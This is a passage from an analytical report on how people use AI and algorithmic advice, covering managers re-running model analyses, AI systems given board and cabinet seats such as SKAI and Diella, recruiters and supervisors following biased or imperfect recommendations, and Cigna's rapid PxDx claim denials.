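The evidence that the chatbot had no effect is weak, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if its advice made no difference as if it did. Averages can also be similar when individuals move in opposite directions. Still, the ratings would have been a poor measure of how much the advice influenced people. Similarly, a manager may be very pleased with a fifth analysis that doesn't change her decision.

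Not everyone who asks for advice wants agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, a participant who valued caring for others might read that staying at home to prepare would help her sustain the friendship without overextending herself.

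Participants were asked which adviser they would consult on a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision. They chose the adviser that agreed with them on both in 31% of cases, and the one that shared only their decision in 29%. People may want to hear an opposing view from someone who understands what matters to them.

Another explanation is possible, because Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire instead of using participants' own choices. Someone who values friendship may still have wanted to stay at home, and may have liked the third adviser for giving her permission to do so. The preference also weakened when participants picked advisers for new tasks, where the balance shifted 12.9 points towards the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision over the one that shared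 only their reasons. The study asked about personal dilemmas, and a manager whose bonus depends on the warehouse has a stronger reason to prefer a "go".

### When another run is worthwhile

Another run can improve a decision only if some possible result would change it. If *s* stands for a possible result, the expected gain is

*G* = Σ P(*s*) × [value of the best choice after *s* − value of the present choice after *s*]

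The bracket is zero whenever a result would not change the decision. The manager should therefore run the analysis again only if a possible result would change her decision and *G* exceeds the combined cost of the delay and the run. A language model brings the cost of the run close to zero, but customers still wait for their deliveries while she decides. Reading the results also takes attention, which was already scarce for the hotel managers who left old prices in place.

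Suppose the warehouse will earn 100,000 euros if the project is sound and lose 100,000 if it isn't. The manager thinks it is 60% likely to be sound, so she would build it, with an expected profit of 20,000. She can first run the model from the earlier example, which recommends "go" for 70% of sound projects and 30% of unsound ones. The model has a 46% chance of recommending against building, which would lower her estimate to 39%. She would then cancel the project and avoid an expected loss of about 22,000 euros. The run is therefore worth 0.46 × 22,000, or about 10,000 euros. She should run the model if waiting for the result costs 4,000 euros, but decide without it if waiting costs 15,000.

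If she had been 80% confident at the start, a recommendation against building would have lowered her confidence to 63%. She would still have built the warehouse, so the run would have been worth nothing. But two recommendations against it would have changed her mind, so running the model twice would have been worth about 2,600 euros. When runs are cheap, she should consider the value of a whole batch and set its size before she sees any results.

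Under the rule, she sometimes asks again after an unwelcome answer. If she starts at 60% confidence, a first "go" raises her estimate to 78%. A refusal after that would only return her to 60%, so she stops asking and builds. If the first answer is a refusal, her estimate falls to 39%, and a second independent run is worth about 9,000 euros. A second refusal lowers it to 22%. One more "go" would then not be enough to justify building, so she cancels the project. Until then she looks like a manager who is searching for a "go", but she counts the refusals. A "go" after one refusal leaves her at 60%, whereas a manager who had deleted the refusal would claim 78%.

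These values assume that the two runs make independent errors. If the second run copied the first answer in 80% of cases, its value would fall from about 9,000 euros to 1,800, less than the 4,000 it costs to wait. She would do better to call two customers who might use the warehouse.

Managers seldom know probabilities like these, but they can apply the first half of the rule without them. They should also consider whose decision the result might change. The operations director may be certain about the warehouse and still have good reason to rerun the forecast for Langley's communication purpose, if the finance director would accept a version that uses his own cost figures.

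The calculation also assumes a fixed set of options, but a new run may suggest one that nobody had thought of. Langley and colleagues describe a father and daughter who try every couch in a furniture shop without success. Then the daughter spots a black stool, and within an hour they have chosen a table, chairs and cutlery to go with it. Repeating the original question is unlikely to produce a new option, so a manager who wants one should ask the model for different options.

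None of these studies measured how often managers re-run an AI analysis at work, or why. Langley observed real organisations, but before language models existed, and the recent experiments used crowdworkers, online participants or the models alone. A company could count repeated questions in its own logs, although it would miss any that managers asked through private accounts. It could also compare how often managers ask again after recommendations they like and ones they dislike. A difference would not prove that they were looking for the answer they wanted, since the careful manager in the example also asks again only after a refusal. The company would also need to check whether a manager's report to her director includes the earlier answers.

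## AI systems given a seat on a board or in a cabinet

A manager who re-runs an analysis can keep the answers to herself. Some organisations have instead publicised their use of AI by giving a system a name, a title and a formal position. Four systems that received such positions had quite different powers, at least on paper:

| System | Organisation | Position | Announced power |
|---|---|---|---|
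| VITAL | Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund | Board member (2014) | Vote on investments |
| Aiden Insight | IHC, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Board observer (2024) | Advise without a vote |
| SKAI | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund | Board member (2025) | Vote on board decisions |
| Diella | Government of Albania | Minister (2025) | Assess bids and award public contracts |

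Having a vote is a poor guide to influence, because a board could follow a non-voting observer's advice every time and still outvote one of its members at every meeting.

### VITAL and the investments it may have prevented

Deep Knowledge Ventures specialised in companies working on age-related disease and regenerative medicine. Its announcement, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), describes VITAL, a machine learning program that analysed financing trends in databases of life science companies to predict successful investments. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would be the sixth board member and vote on investments like the others. Charles Groome of the firm told Business Insider that the goal was "to draw attention", and spoke of developing VITAL as an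 independent decision-maker.

The board could agree to count a program's vote, but a program can't owe duties to investors or pay them damages. The fund and its human directors therefore remained responsible for the investments.

Dmitry Kaminskiy, the fund's managing partner, later claimed that VITAL had saved it by keeping the directors away from "overhyped projects". His claim appears in *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, a press article reposted by the AI company Appier. It is the strongest claim of influence for any of the four systems, but it is hard to check without knowing which projects the directors wanted before they saw VITAL's analysis. Many biotechnology start-ups fail, so a program that rejected projects at random would also have kept the fund out of some failures.

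Alan Finkel, then Australia's chief scientist, told a governance conference that VITAL was still on the board and a successor was waiting, according to AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*. But the British company that developed VITAL closed in 2017, and there seems to be no recent account of the program in use.

### Aiden Insight, an observer without a vote

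IHC was the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, worth 238 billion dollars, when it announced Aiden Insight, according to Fortune (2024). The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes Aiden as a non-voting board observer. Human directors therefore remained responsible for every decision, and the company avoided the question of whether software can be a director.

Aiden first attended a board meeting on 6 May 2024, when it analysed decades of business data, financial reports and market trends, according to Aletihad's *IHC’s Aiden Insight sets new benchmark for integration of AI* (2024). Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* reports that IHC introduced a second version in 2025, which gave the board strategic recommendations at its meeting on the first quarter's results. IHC, Aiden's sponsor, credits it with better board decisions in press releases,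 but these claims are too general to trace any decision to Aiden.

Aiden's software, or at least IHC's description of it, has also changed. IHC (2024) said the technology company G42 powered Aiden in collaboration with Microsoft. According to a later company release on Zawya, another firm, aleria, developed it entirely in the United Arab Emirates. A company can replace an AI observer's software and keep the same name, so the board might not notice the change as it would with a human observer. A record of the AI's advice would therefore need to include the software version.

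### SKAI and its votes in favour

Kazakhstan's government, the only shareholder of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board on 26 September 2025, on a pilot basis. The fund controls assets worth around 40% of the country's GDP, according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests*. A week after the appointment, the fund presented SKAI to the president at a technology forum. Nurlan Zhakupov, who then ran the fund, called the appointment a "quantum leap". According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI is an independent board member with voting rights, is built on a Kazakh language model, and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008.

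In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation told reporters that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items, and had written an opinion on every item before voting (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). That makes between 18 and 42 votes. SKAI and the other members voted in favour of practically everything.

These votes are very unlikely to have changed any decisions. Until 20 December 2025, the board had six human members, so SKAI could decide a simple-majority vote only if they split three to three. SKAI also approved almost every proposal, so its voting record is little evidence that it assessed them.

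Unanimous approval is common on boards because staff often settle disputed points before a proposal arrives. SKAI's opinions could also have changed a member's mind before the vote. The passage on SKAI in Samruk-Kazyna's annual report for 2025 repeats the figure of six meetings but lists no recommendations or votes.

Kazakhstan's financial regulator disputes that SKAI can be a director. An association of minority shareholders asked the regulator about the appointment and published its answer in January 2026. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes the regulator as saying that only a natural person may sit on the board of a joint-stock company, including a state-owned one. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal liability.

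The fund had defended the appointment by citing a law that lets its shareholder elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's analysis, replies that this law determines who elects directors and does not change who is eligible. Ospanov also notes that directors may not delegate their work, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents, configure it and perhaps sign its absentee ballots. He advises investors to get written assurances that they will be compensated if a court invalidates a decision SKAI took part in.

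Such a challenge may be unlikely. Only a shareholder whose interests the decision harmed, or a director who missed the meeting or voted against it, could bring one. The sole shareholder appointed SKAI, and the directors seldom vote against anything.

SKAI's independence is also doubtful because of its ties to the management that a board oversees. It runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies, and a member of the fund's management speaks for it in public. A human director with similar ties would probably fail a conflict-of-interest test. The fund had told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its reporting for 2025, counts four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI only as a member.

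The fund's website still listed SKAI in August 2026. On 12 November, anti-corruption officers detained Zhakupov and the head of the state railway, according to Trend's *Tokayev tasks new Samruk-Kazyna chief with reforming fund's operations*. Reuters reports that the authorities then charged both men with corruption, and that neither they nor their representatives could be reached for comment. On 1 December the government appointed a new head of the fund, and President Tokayev criticised its boards of directors as ineffective and called for comprehensive reform (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). Speaking about the wider economy rather than SKAI, he also said that AI should not become "a toy", according to Qazinform's *Kazakh President orders Government to review Samruk-Kazyna management by March 2027*.

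The arrests illustrate how little a board member can do about corruption if it sees only the papers that management sends. They don't show that SKAI failed, because the charges remain unproven and the conduct behind them may never have come before the board.

### Diella and the public contracts

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced on 11 September 2025 that he was appointing Diella, an AI system, as a minister. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the government's public services portal. As a minister it would independently assess every bid for a public contract, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reports that Diella would also award the contracts, and that the aim was to eliminate human involvement in the bidding.

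A week later, Diella addressed parliament through an avatar and said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). The speech suggests that Diella would advise and humans would approve, whereas the announcement had suggested that it would decide alone. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* noted that it was unclear how much human oversight there would be.

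Legal responsibility was clearer. The president's decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for creating and operating Diella.

Diella has since become well known, but there seems to be no public record of it awarding a contract. In February 2026 it won an international award that drew more than 1,500 submissions, according to the German broadcaster DW. The actor who lent Diella her face and voice has sued over their use, and told DW she had worried about what her digital double would say in parliament. People in the government chose the minister's words. The government also planned 83 AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament. It expected them to be working by the end of 2026, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

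### What a seat can achieve without a decision

The appointments brought their sponsors attention before the systems had done any work. Samruk-Kazyna presented SKAI to the president before its first board meeting. Both SKAI and Diella have avatars of women in national dress, which make the systems easier to show to the public but add nothing to the analysis of an investment or a bid. This is symbolic use as Feldman and March described it, except that the organisation displays the adviser as well as the analysis.

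Giving an AI system a seat also supports a claim of impartiality, because the system has no relatives to favour and cannot pocket a bribe. But people can still rig a contract before the system assesses the bids. If an official writes a road tender so that bidders must own a machine that only one local company has, Diella could apply the same rules to all five bids and would still have to reject four of them. The favoured company would win, and the government could say that an incorruptible minister had chosen it.

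Finally, a system with a seat can attract blame that belongs to people. If an investment fails, directors can point out that SKAI also supported it. This shouldn't protect them in court, since they cast their own votes and SKAI has no liability to share, but it may protect their reputations. SKAI's support for a proposal can also discourage dissent, because a director who opposes both SKAI and her colleagues will look especially foolish if she is wrong.

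### The case for giving AI a formal role

Sponsors have better reasons than publicity for giving an AI system a seat. SKAI can search 17 years of board decisions before each meeting, which no part-time director has time to do. It could flag that a proposal contradicts a condition the board set in 2014, or that a similar project ran far over budget. A formal position also means the board hears the system's advice at every meeting, whereas a manager can stop opening a tool she dislikes.

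Another possible benefit is consistency, since a system can apply the same criteria to the last proposal of the day as to the first. The fund could test this by submitting an old proposal twice with different company names. Consistency with past decisions is less valuable if those decisions were bad. Tokayev said that large-scale corruption had also existed under the fund's previous management, so some of the decisions SKAI learns from may be bad.

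The best argument for Diella is that software is harder to bribe than an official and can leave a complete record. SamSearch's *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency*, a page on a vendor's website, quotes Rama's plan for a process that would run entirely on screen, from market research to contract monitoring, with every step traceable. Such a record could expose the rigged road tender by showing auditors who added the requirement for the machine. However, Albania could get much of that benefit by keeping the same record without an AI minister.

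### A test for a symbolic seat

A system has a working role if decisions would differ without it. To find out, an organisation can record what members intended before they saw the system's recommendation on each item, what the system recommended, and what was decided. The first of these is the most important, and it is easy to collect if each member writes down a provisional vote.

Suppose a board considers 40 proposals, and the system agrees with the members' provisional decision on 34. In the other six cases, the board keeps its own decision four times and changes it twice. Adherence is 90%, because the final decision matches the recommendation on 36 proposals, but the system can have changed the outcome of only two. If several years passed without the board changing a decision in this way, the seat would be symbolic as far as decisions are concerned.

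Members might have changed their minds anyway, after talking to each other. The board could separate the two influences by choosing half of the proposals at random and keeping the system's opinion on them sealed until after the vote. Members might, for example, abandon their provisional decision on five of the 20 proposals where they see the opinion, and on one of the 20 where they don't. If the opinions made no difference, chance alone would still put at least five of the six changes in the first group about 9% of the time. A board that decides four items a meeting would therefore need more than one year's proposals to be confident that the opinions had an effect.

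The test could miss a system that is useful mainly as a safeguard, because a good system will usually agree with the board if the proposals are usually sound. To check for this, staff could add a hidden conflict of interest or a wrong total to copies of a few old proposals and see whether the system finds it. The test also measures the system's influence rather than its quality, since the system may lead members to abandon a good decision for a bad one. Deep Knowledge Ventures could have checked VITAL's quality by tracking the companies VITAL rejected and comparing them with those the fund backed.

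Procurement officials could rank the bids before they see Diella's ranking, and the government could publish both rankings with the award. If Diella awards contracts without anyone's approval, the record should also show who can reverse an award and how often they do. Samruk-Kazyna would have the least to change, because SKAI already writes an opinion on every item. The fund would only need to collect its directors' provisional votes and publish them with SKAI's opinions, leaving out anything commercially secret.

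## Recruiters and supervisors who follow or bend AI assessments of people

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI system changed a board's decision. Researchers studying hiring and performance reviews have avoided this problem by running experiments in which they controlled the advice.

### Recruiters with better and worse tools

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. He asked them to pick every applicant whose mathematical ability was above a certain level and to ignore everything else. He had built the CVs from the records of people who took a maths test in an international survey of adult skills, so he knew which applicants qualified. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about 40 dollars on average, plus up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

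About a quarter of the recruiters worked without a tool. The others received recommendations from one of three kinds of tool, which were right in about 75%, about 85% and more than 99% of cases, and they knew which kind they had. The first 12 CVs were practice, and after each one recruiters learned whether they had been right. The results cover the other 32 CVs and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

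| Accuracy of the tool | Followed the tool | Correct decisions | Time per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with a good but imperfect tool stop paying attention and do worse than those with a weaker one. The evidence on behaviour is fairly strong. Recruiters whose tool was 85% accurate followed it more often and spent 11 seconds less on each CV than those whose tool was 75% accurate, although they clicked on about as many sections.

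The evidence that they made worse decisions is weak. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that took the recruiter's confidence into account. On that scale, the group with the weaker tool scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have got 85% of decisions right by accepting every recommendation. They got about 74%. Recruiters followed each tool less often than it was right, so they must have rejected correct recommendations more often than they accepted wrong ones. The figures for the 85% tool imply that recruiters rejected about 18 correct recommendations and accepted about 7 wrong ones in every 100 decisions. Collins would remove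 the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this one.

He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The instructions described the 85% tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the 75% tool as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording rather than to the percentages.

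The tools' effects also seemed to depend on recruiters' experience. The 75% tool raised the accuracy of recruiters who considered themselves experienced by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 points for the rest. The nearly perfect tool raised the experienced recruiters' accuracy by 10.9 points, compared with 16.8 for the rest, because the experienced ones overrode it more often. But only 49 of the recruiters in the results were less experienced, or about 12 for each tool, so these comparisons are rough.

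### Why better advice can reduce checking

Dell'Acqua explains the mechanism with a model. A recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision and nothing from a wrong one. She can check a CV thoroughly at a cost *C*, and checking always reveals the right answer. The tool gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1. If a share *p* of applicants are good enough, the probability that an applicant with score *s* is one of them is

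P = *p* *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / [*p* *s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹]

where *a* measures the tool's precision. The recruiter checks the CV only if P lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, the tool is so likely to be right that checking costs more than it is worth. A more precise tool pushes P towards 0 or 1 for most applicants, so she checks fewer of them.

When half of all applicants are good enough, an *a* of 2 gives a tool that is right 75% of the time, and an *a* of about 2.74 gives one that is right 85% of the time. The model then predicts the following:

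| Cost of checking | CVs checked, 75% tool | CVs checked, 85% tool | Wrong decisions, 75% tool | Wrong decisions, 85% tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 49% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 32% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 9.0% | 7.1% |

The recruiter always checks less with the better tool, but she makes worse decisions with it only if checking takes little effort, because she would then have caught most of the weaker tool's errors herself. If checking takes a lot of effort, she relies heavily on either tool and does better with the more accurate one.

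The model overstates recruiters' accuracy by assuming that checking never fails. In the experiment, recruiters without a tool were right only 72% of the time, so a closer look at a CV often led to the wrong answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that the tension between good advice and effort would remain without it.

The recorded times also don't quite fit the model, which predicts that recruiters without a tool will put in the most effort because they have no recommendations to rely on. These recruiters spent 20 seconds on each CV, about the same as those with the 85% tool, while those with the 75% tool spent 30 seconds. Perhaps a tool that is often wrong gives people a reason to look again whenever they disagree with it.

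The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua was a post-doctoral fellow, counts the study among its foundational research. But the result is early: it is based on prediction tools that software engineers had built by 2020, and Collins still described the study as unpublished in December 2024. Two later hiring experiments examined a different fault in the advice, a bias towards one group of applicants.

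### Biased recommendations about equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether human reviewers would correct a racial bias in an AI system's recommendations. Their 528 participants came from an online research platform in the United States and were not professional recruiters. Each participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

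Two of the candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore chose two candidates from one group and one from the other, so every choice favoured one group.

Participants made their first choice without advice. In three further rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was based on three real language models, which preferred white candidates about three times in four. Wilson and colleagues also tested the reverse of each bias. The table shows the estimated share of choices that favoured white candidates, for eight well-paid jobs such as construction manager and eight low-paid ones such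 as housekeeper.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured white candidates about 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured the other group about 75% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the moderate biases almost exactly. They departed slightly from the severe ones but still followed them in about 85 to 90% of choices.

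Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants lost nothing by following the system's recommendation. With four minutes and no reason to prefer either candidate, they could sensibly use it to break the tie. Discrimination arises when the recommendations favor the same group in many such ties. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers can pass on a bias in this way, but it can't show whether they would follow a recommendation to reject a clearly better candidate.

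Participants who called the recommendations unimportant were still influenced by some of them. Their choices shifted by only about 4 percentage points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones, but by about 49 points when an equally severe bias went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to recognise, although they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

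The researchers also tested whether taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates would reduce bias. Some participants took it first, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. University of Washington (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% among people who took the test first.

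The paper supports a weaker claim. People who took the test first tended to be less stereotypical in which group they favoured for which kind of job, by up to about 13 percentage points, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The paper also reports no significant change in how closely people followed the recommendations. Replacing biased recommendations with neutral ones had a much larger effect, as participants then favoured each group about equally often.

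### Professionals who knew the tool might discriminate

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

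About a third of the professionals decided alone, and the others had one of two AI tools. The first tool used gender and nationality in its predictions, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The second ignored both. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants which tool they had, and warned those with the first that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory tool as the fair one. The fair tool reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, German participants tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italian participants tended to say they preferred Italian ones. They could still act on those preferences by overriding the fair tool. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They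 also asked for better guidance on when to override.

The European Commission's researchers have summarised this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that participants "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow a biased tool as a fair one. Both can be true, because people who seldom follow advice may be equally unlikely to follow either kind of tool.

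The professionals may have relied on the advice less than the American participants because their applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and because they earned money for choosing well. The Americans received a fixed fee for choosing between equally good candidates. Neither experiment repeated Dell'Acqua's comparison of more and less accurate tools, but in both, human review failed to remove the bias in the advice.

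### Managers who avoid harsh ratings

Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee's relationships with customers. An algorithm recommended either a high or a low rating, and managers could use the recommendation or rely on their own judgement. The experiment appeared in *The Accounting Review*, and UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes it.

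About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. Further analysis linked their reluctance to a fear of damaging their relationship with the employee, not a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed.

The researchers also varied how much control managers had over the algorithm. Some could change nothing. Others could change the final score (output adjustment), or the weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback (process adjustment).

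Suppose customers give an employee 80 points for friendliness and 40 for speed, and the algorithm weights the two equally, for a rating of 60. With output adjustment, the manager might raise the 60 to 65 without learning how it was calculated. With process adjustment, she might decide that friendliness matters more in this job and give it three-quarters of the weight, which would raise the rating to 70.

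Output adjustment did not make managers more willing to use a low rating, although earlier research on tasks such as sales forecasting had suggested it might. Process adjustment raised the use of low ratings to 63%, about the same as for high ratings. Neither kind of adjustment affected the use of high ratings, probably because managers saw no reason to question a result they liked.

According to UNSW Business School, process adjustment worked because managers felt they understood how the algorithm reached its result. Neither time spent experimenting with it nor a general sense of autonomy explained the effect. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, a 2022 conference abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the experiment, gives the same two explanations: a wish to protect the relationship and a sense of understanding the algorithm better.

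Using the algorithm more doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. In the example with invented numbers, the manager who changes the weights has used the algorithm and still raised the employee's rating by ten points. She may have corrected a poor formula, or she may have tried different weights until she found a rating she could comfortably explain. An organisation that allows process adjustment could ask managers to set the weights for a whole team before they see anyone's score.

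The sample size also limits the precision of the figures. If the researchers divided the managers equally between the six combinations of rating and control, each group had about 40 people. A rise from 42% to 63% would then mean about eight more managers used the low rating.

Humphreys recommends that organisations look for selective overrides in their own records. A company could compare how often each manager accepts high and low ratings, but a difference would not prove leniency, because a real algorithm may be less accurate when it gives low ratings. It might, for instance, underrate an employee who deals with the angriest customers. In the experiment, managers saw either a high or a low rating at random, so such differences between employees cannot explain the result.

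### Why people might treat strangers and colleagues differently

Participants in the American CV experiment mostly followed the AI system, while many managers avoided giving an employee low ratings. The experiments differ in their tasks, participants and measures, so any explanation of the contrast is an inference.

The most likely reason is that a supervisor who gives a low rating may have to explain it to the employee and then depend on his cooperation the next day, whereas a recruiter may never meet the applicants she rejects. The managers in the rating experiment worried about their relationship with the employee even though he was fictional. A supervisor would probably worry more about a colleague she has known for years.

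How generous people can be also depends on whether places are limited. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to reject two of five candidates, so they could not be kind to everyone. A supervisor can give her whole team high ratings unless the company limits the number of top ratings or makes her divide a fixed bonus. With a fixed bonus, being generous to one employee would leave less money for the others, so rating staff would become more like choosing between applicants.

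Supervisors usually know more than recruiters about the person being assessed. If an algorithm gives an employee a low score, the manager may remember that the employee spent two months training a new colleague. This could be a good reason to override the score, but a manager who wants to avoid an awkward conversation can also use it as an excuse. A recruiter with a stranger's CV has fewer facts to use against a recommendation, whatever her motives.

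The tendency to defer to AI about applicants and resist it about colleagues is also weaker than it first appears. Dell'Acqua's recruiters agreed with the 75%-accurate tool only 53% of the time, although they were judging strangers, and about 60% of managers used the algorithm when its rating was high. With applicants, people seem to respond to how reliable the advice is and what other information they have. With colleagues, they also consider whether the result is unpleasant to deliver.

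A further experiment could separate these explanations. Managers could use the same algorithm to rate their own staff and employees at another branch, with half of the managers anonymous to the people they rate. If relationships are the main reason managers avoid low ratings, they should be more willing to give them when they rate strangers or rate anonymously. If they avoid low ratings equally in every case, they may dislike judging anyone harshly or distrust harsh scores in general. Giving some managers more information about the other branch's employees would show how much knowing about a person matters when there is no relationship to protect.

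## Insurance doctors and job-centre clerks who approve at speed

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent 19 to 30 seconds on each CV. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused, according to internal documents reported on by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in 2023.

### Cigna's doctors and the PxDx list

Laws in many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Cigna calls these doctors medical directors. Usually a nurse screens the claim before a medical director examines it. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system shortens this process for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars.

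The system uses a list of the procedures that Cigna accepts for each illness. When a claim includes a blood test, for example, a computer checks whether the list allows that test for the patient's diagnosis. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs the denial electronically along with many others. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors did not see any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

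Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, that is about 100 hours. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna decided it had not been medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. The second doctor seems to have looked at the records before refusing, so a slower review does not guarantee a better decision.

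Former executives said that Cigna had paid many small claims because a conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. A company presentation estimated that, with this change, Cigna would refuse more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than a full review would have cost, so Cigna would probably have gone on paying these claims if the law had forced it to examine each one properly.

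ProPublica's figures do not include an override rate. Former doctors said the numbers on the scorecards were all denials, and there seems to be no published count of how often a medical director refused to sign one. The evidence of rubber-stamping is therefore how quickly the doctors signed and their lack of access to the file.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to pay for routine screenings faster. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes a company statement that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna also said in the statement that the review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care, and that other insurers and the federal Medicare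 agency have long used similar processes. According to ProPublica, Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds.

In its answer to one lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. PxDx seems to be a fairly simple comparison with a list, so "AI" may well be the wrong word for it. Doctors can sign a simple program's output unread as easily as an AI's, although the label can matter in law.

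Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge had to accept the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so most of the ruling depends on them. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so when they used PxDx. The judge replied that the plans' wording clearly rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm while a medical director merely "pushes the button". He added that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

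The judge did find that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had received none, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. The judge let the other three proceed with their claim that Cigna had breached its duties in running the plans.

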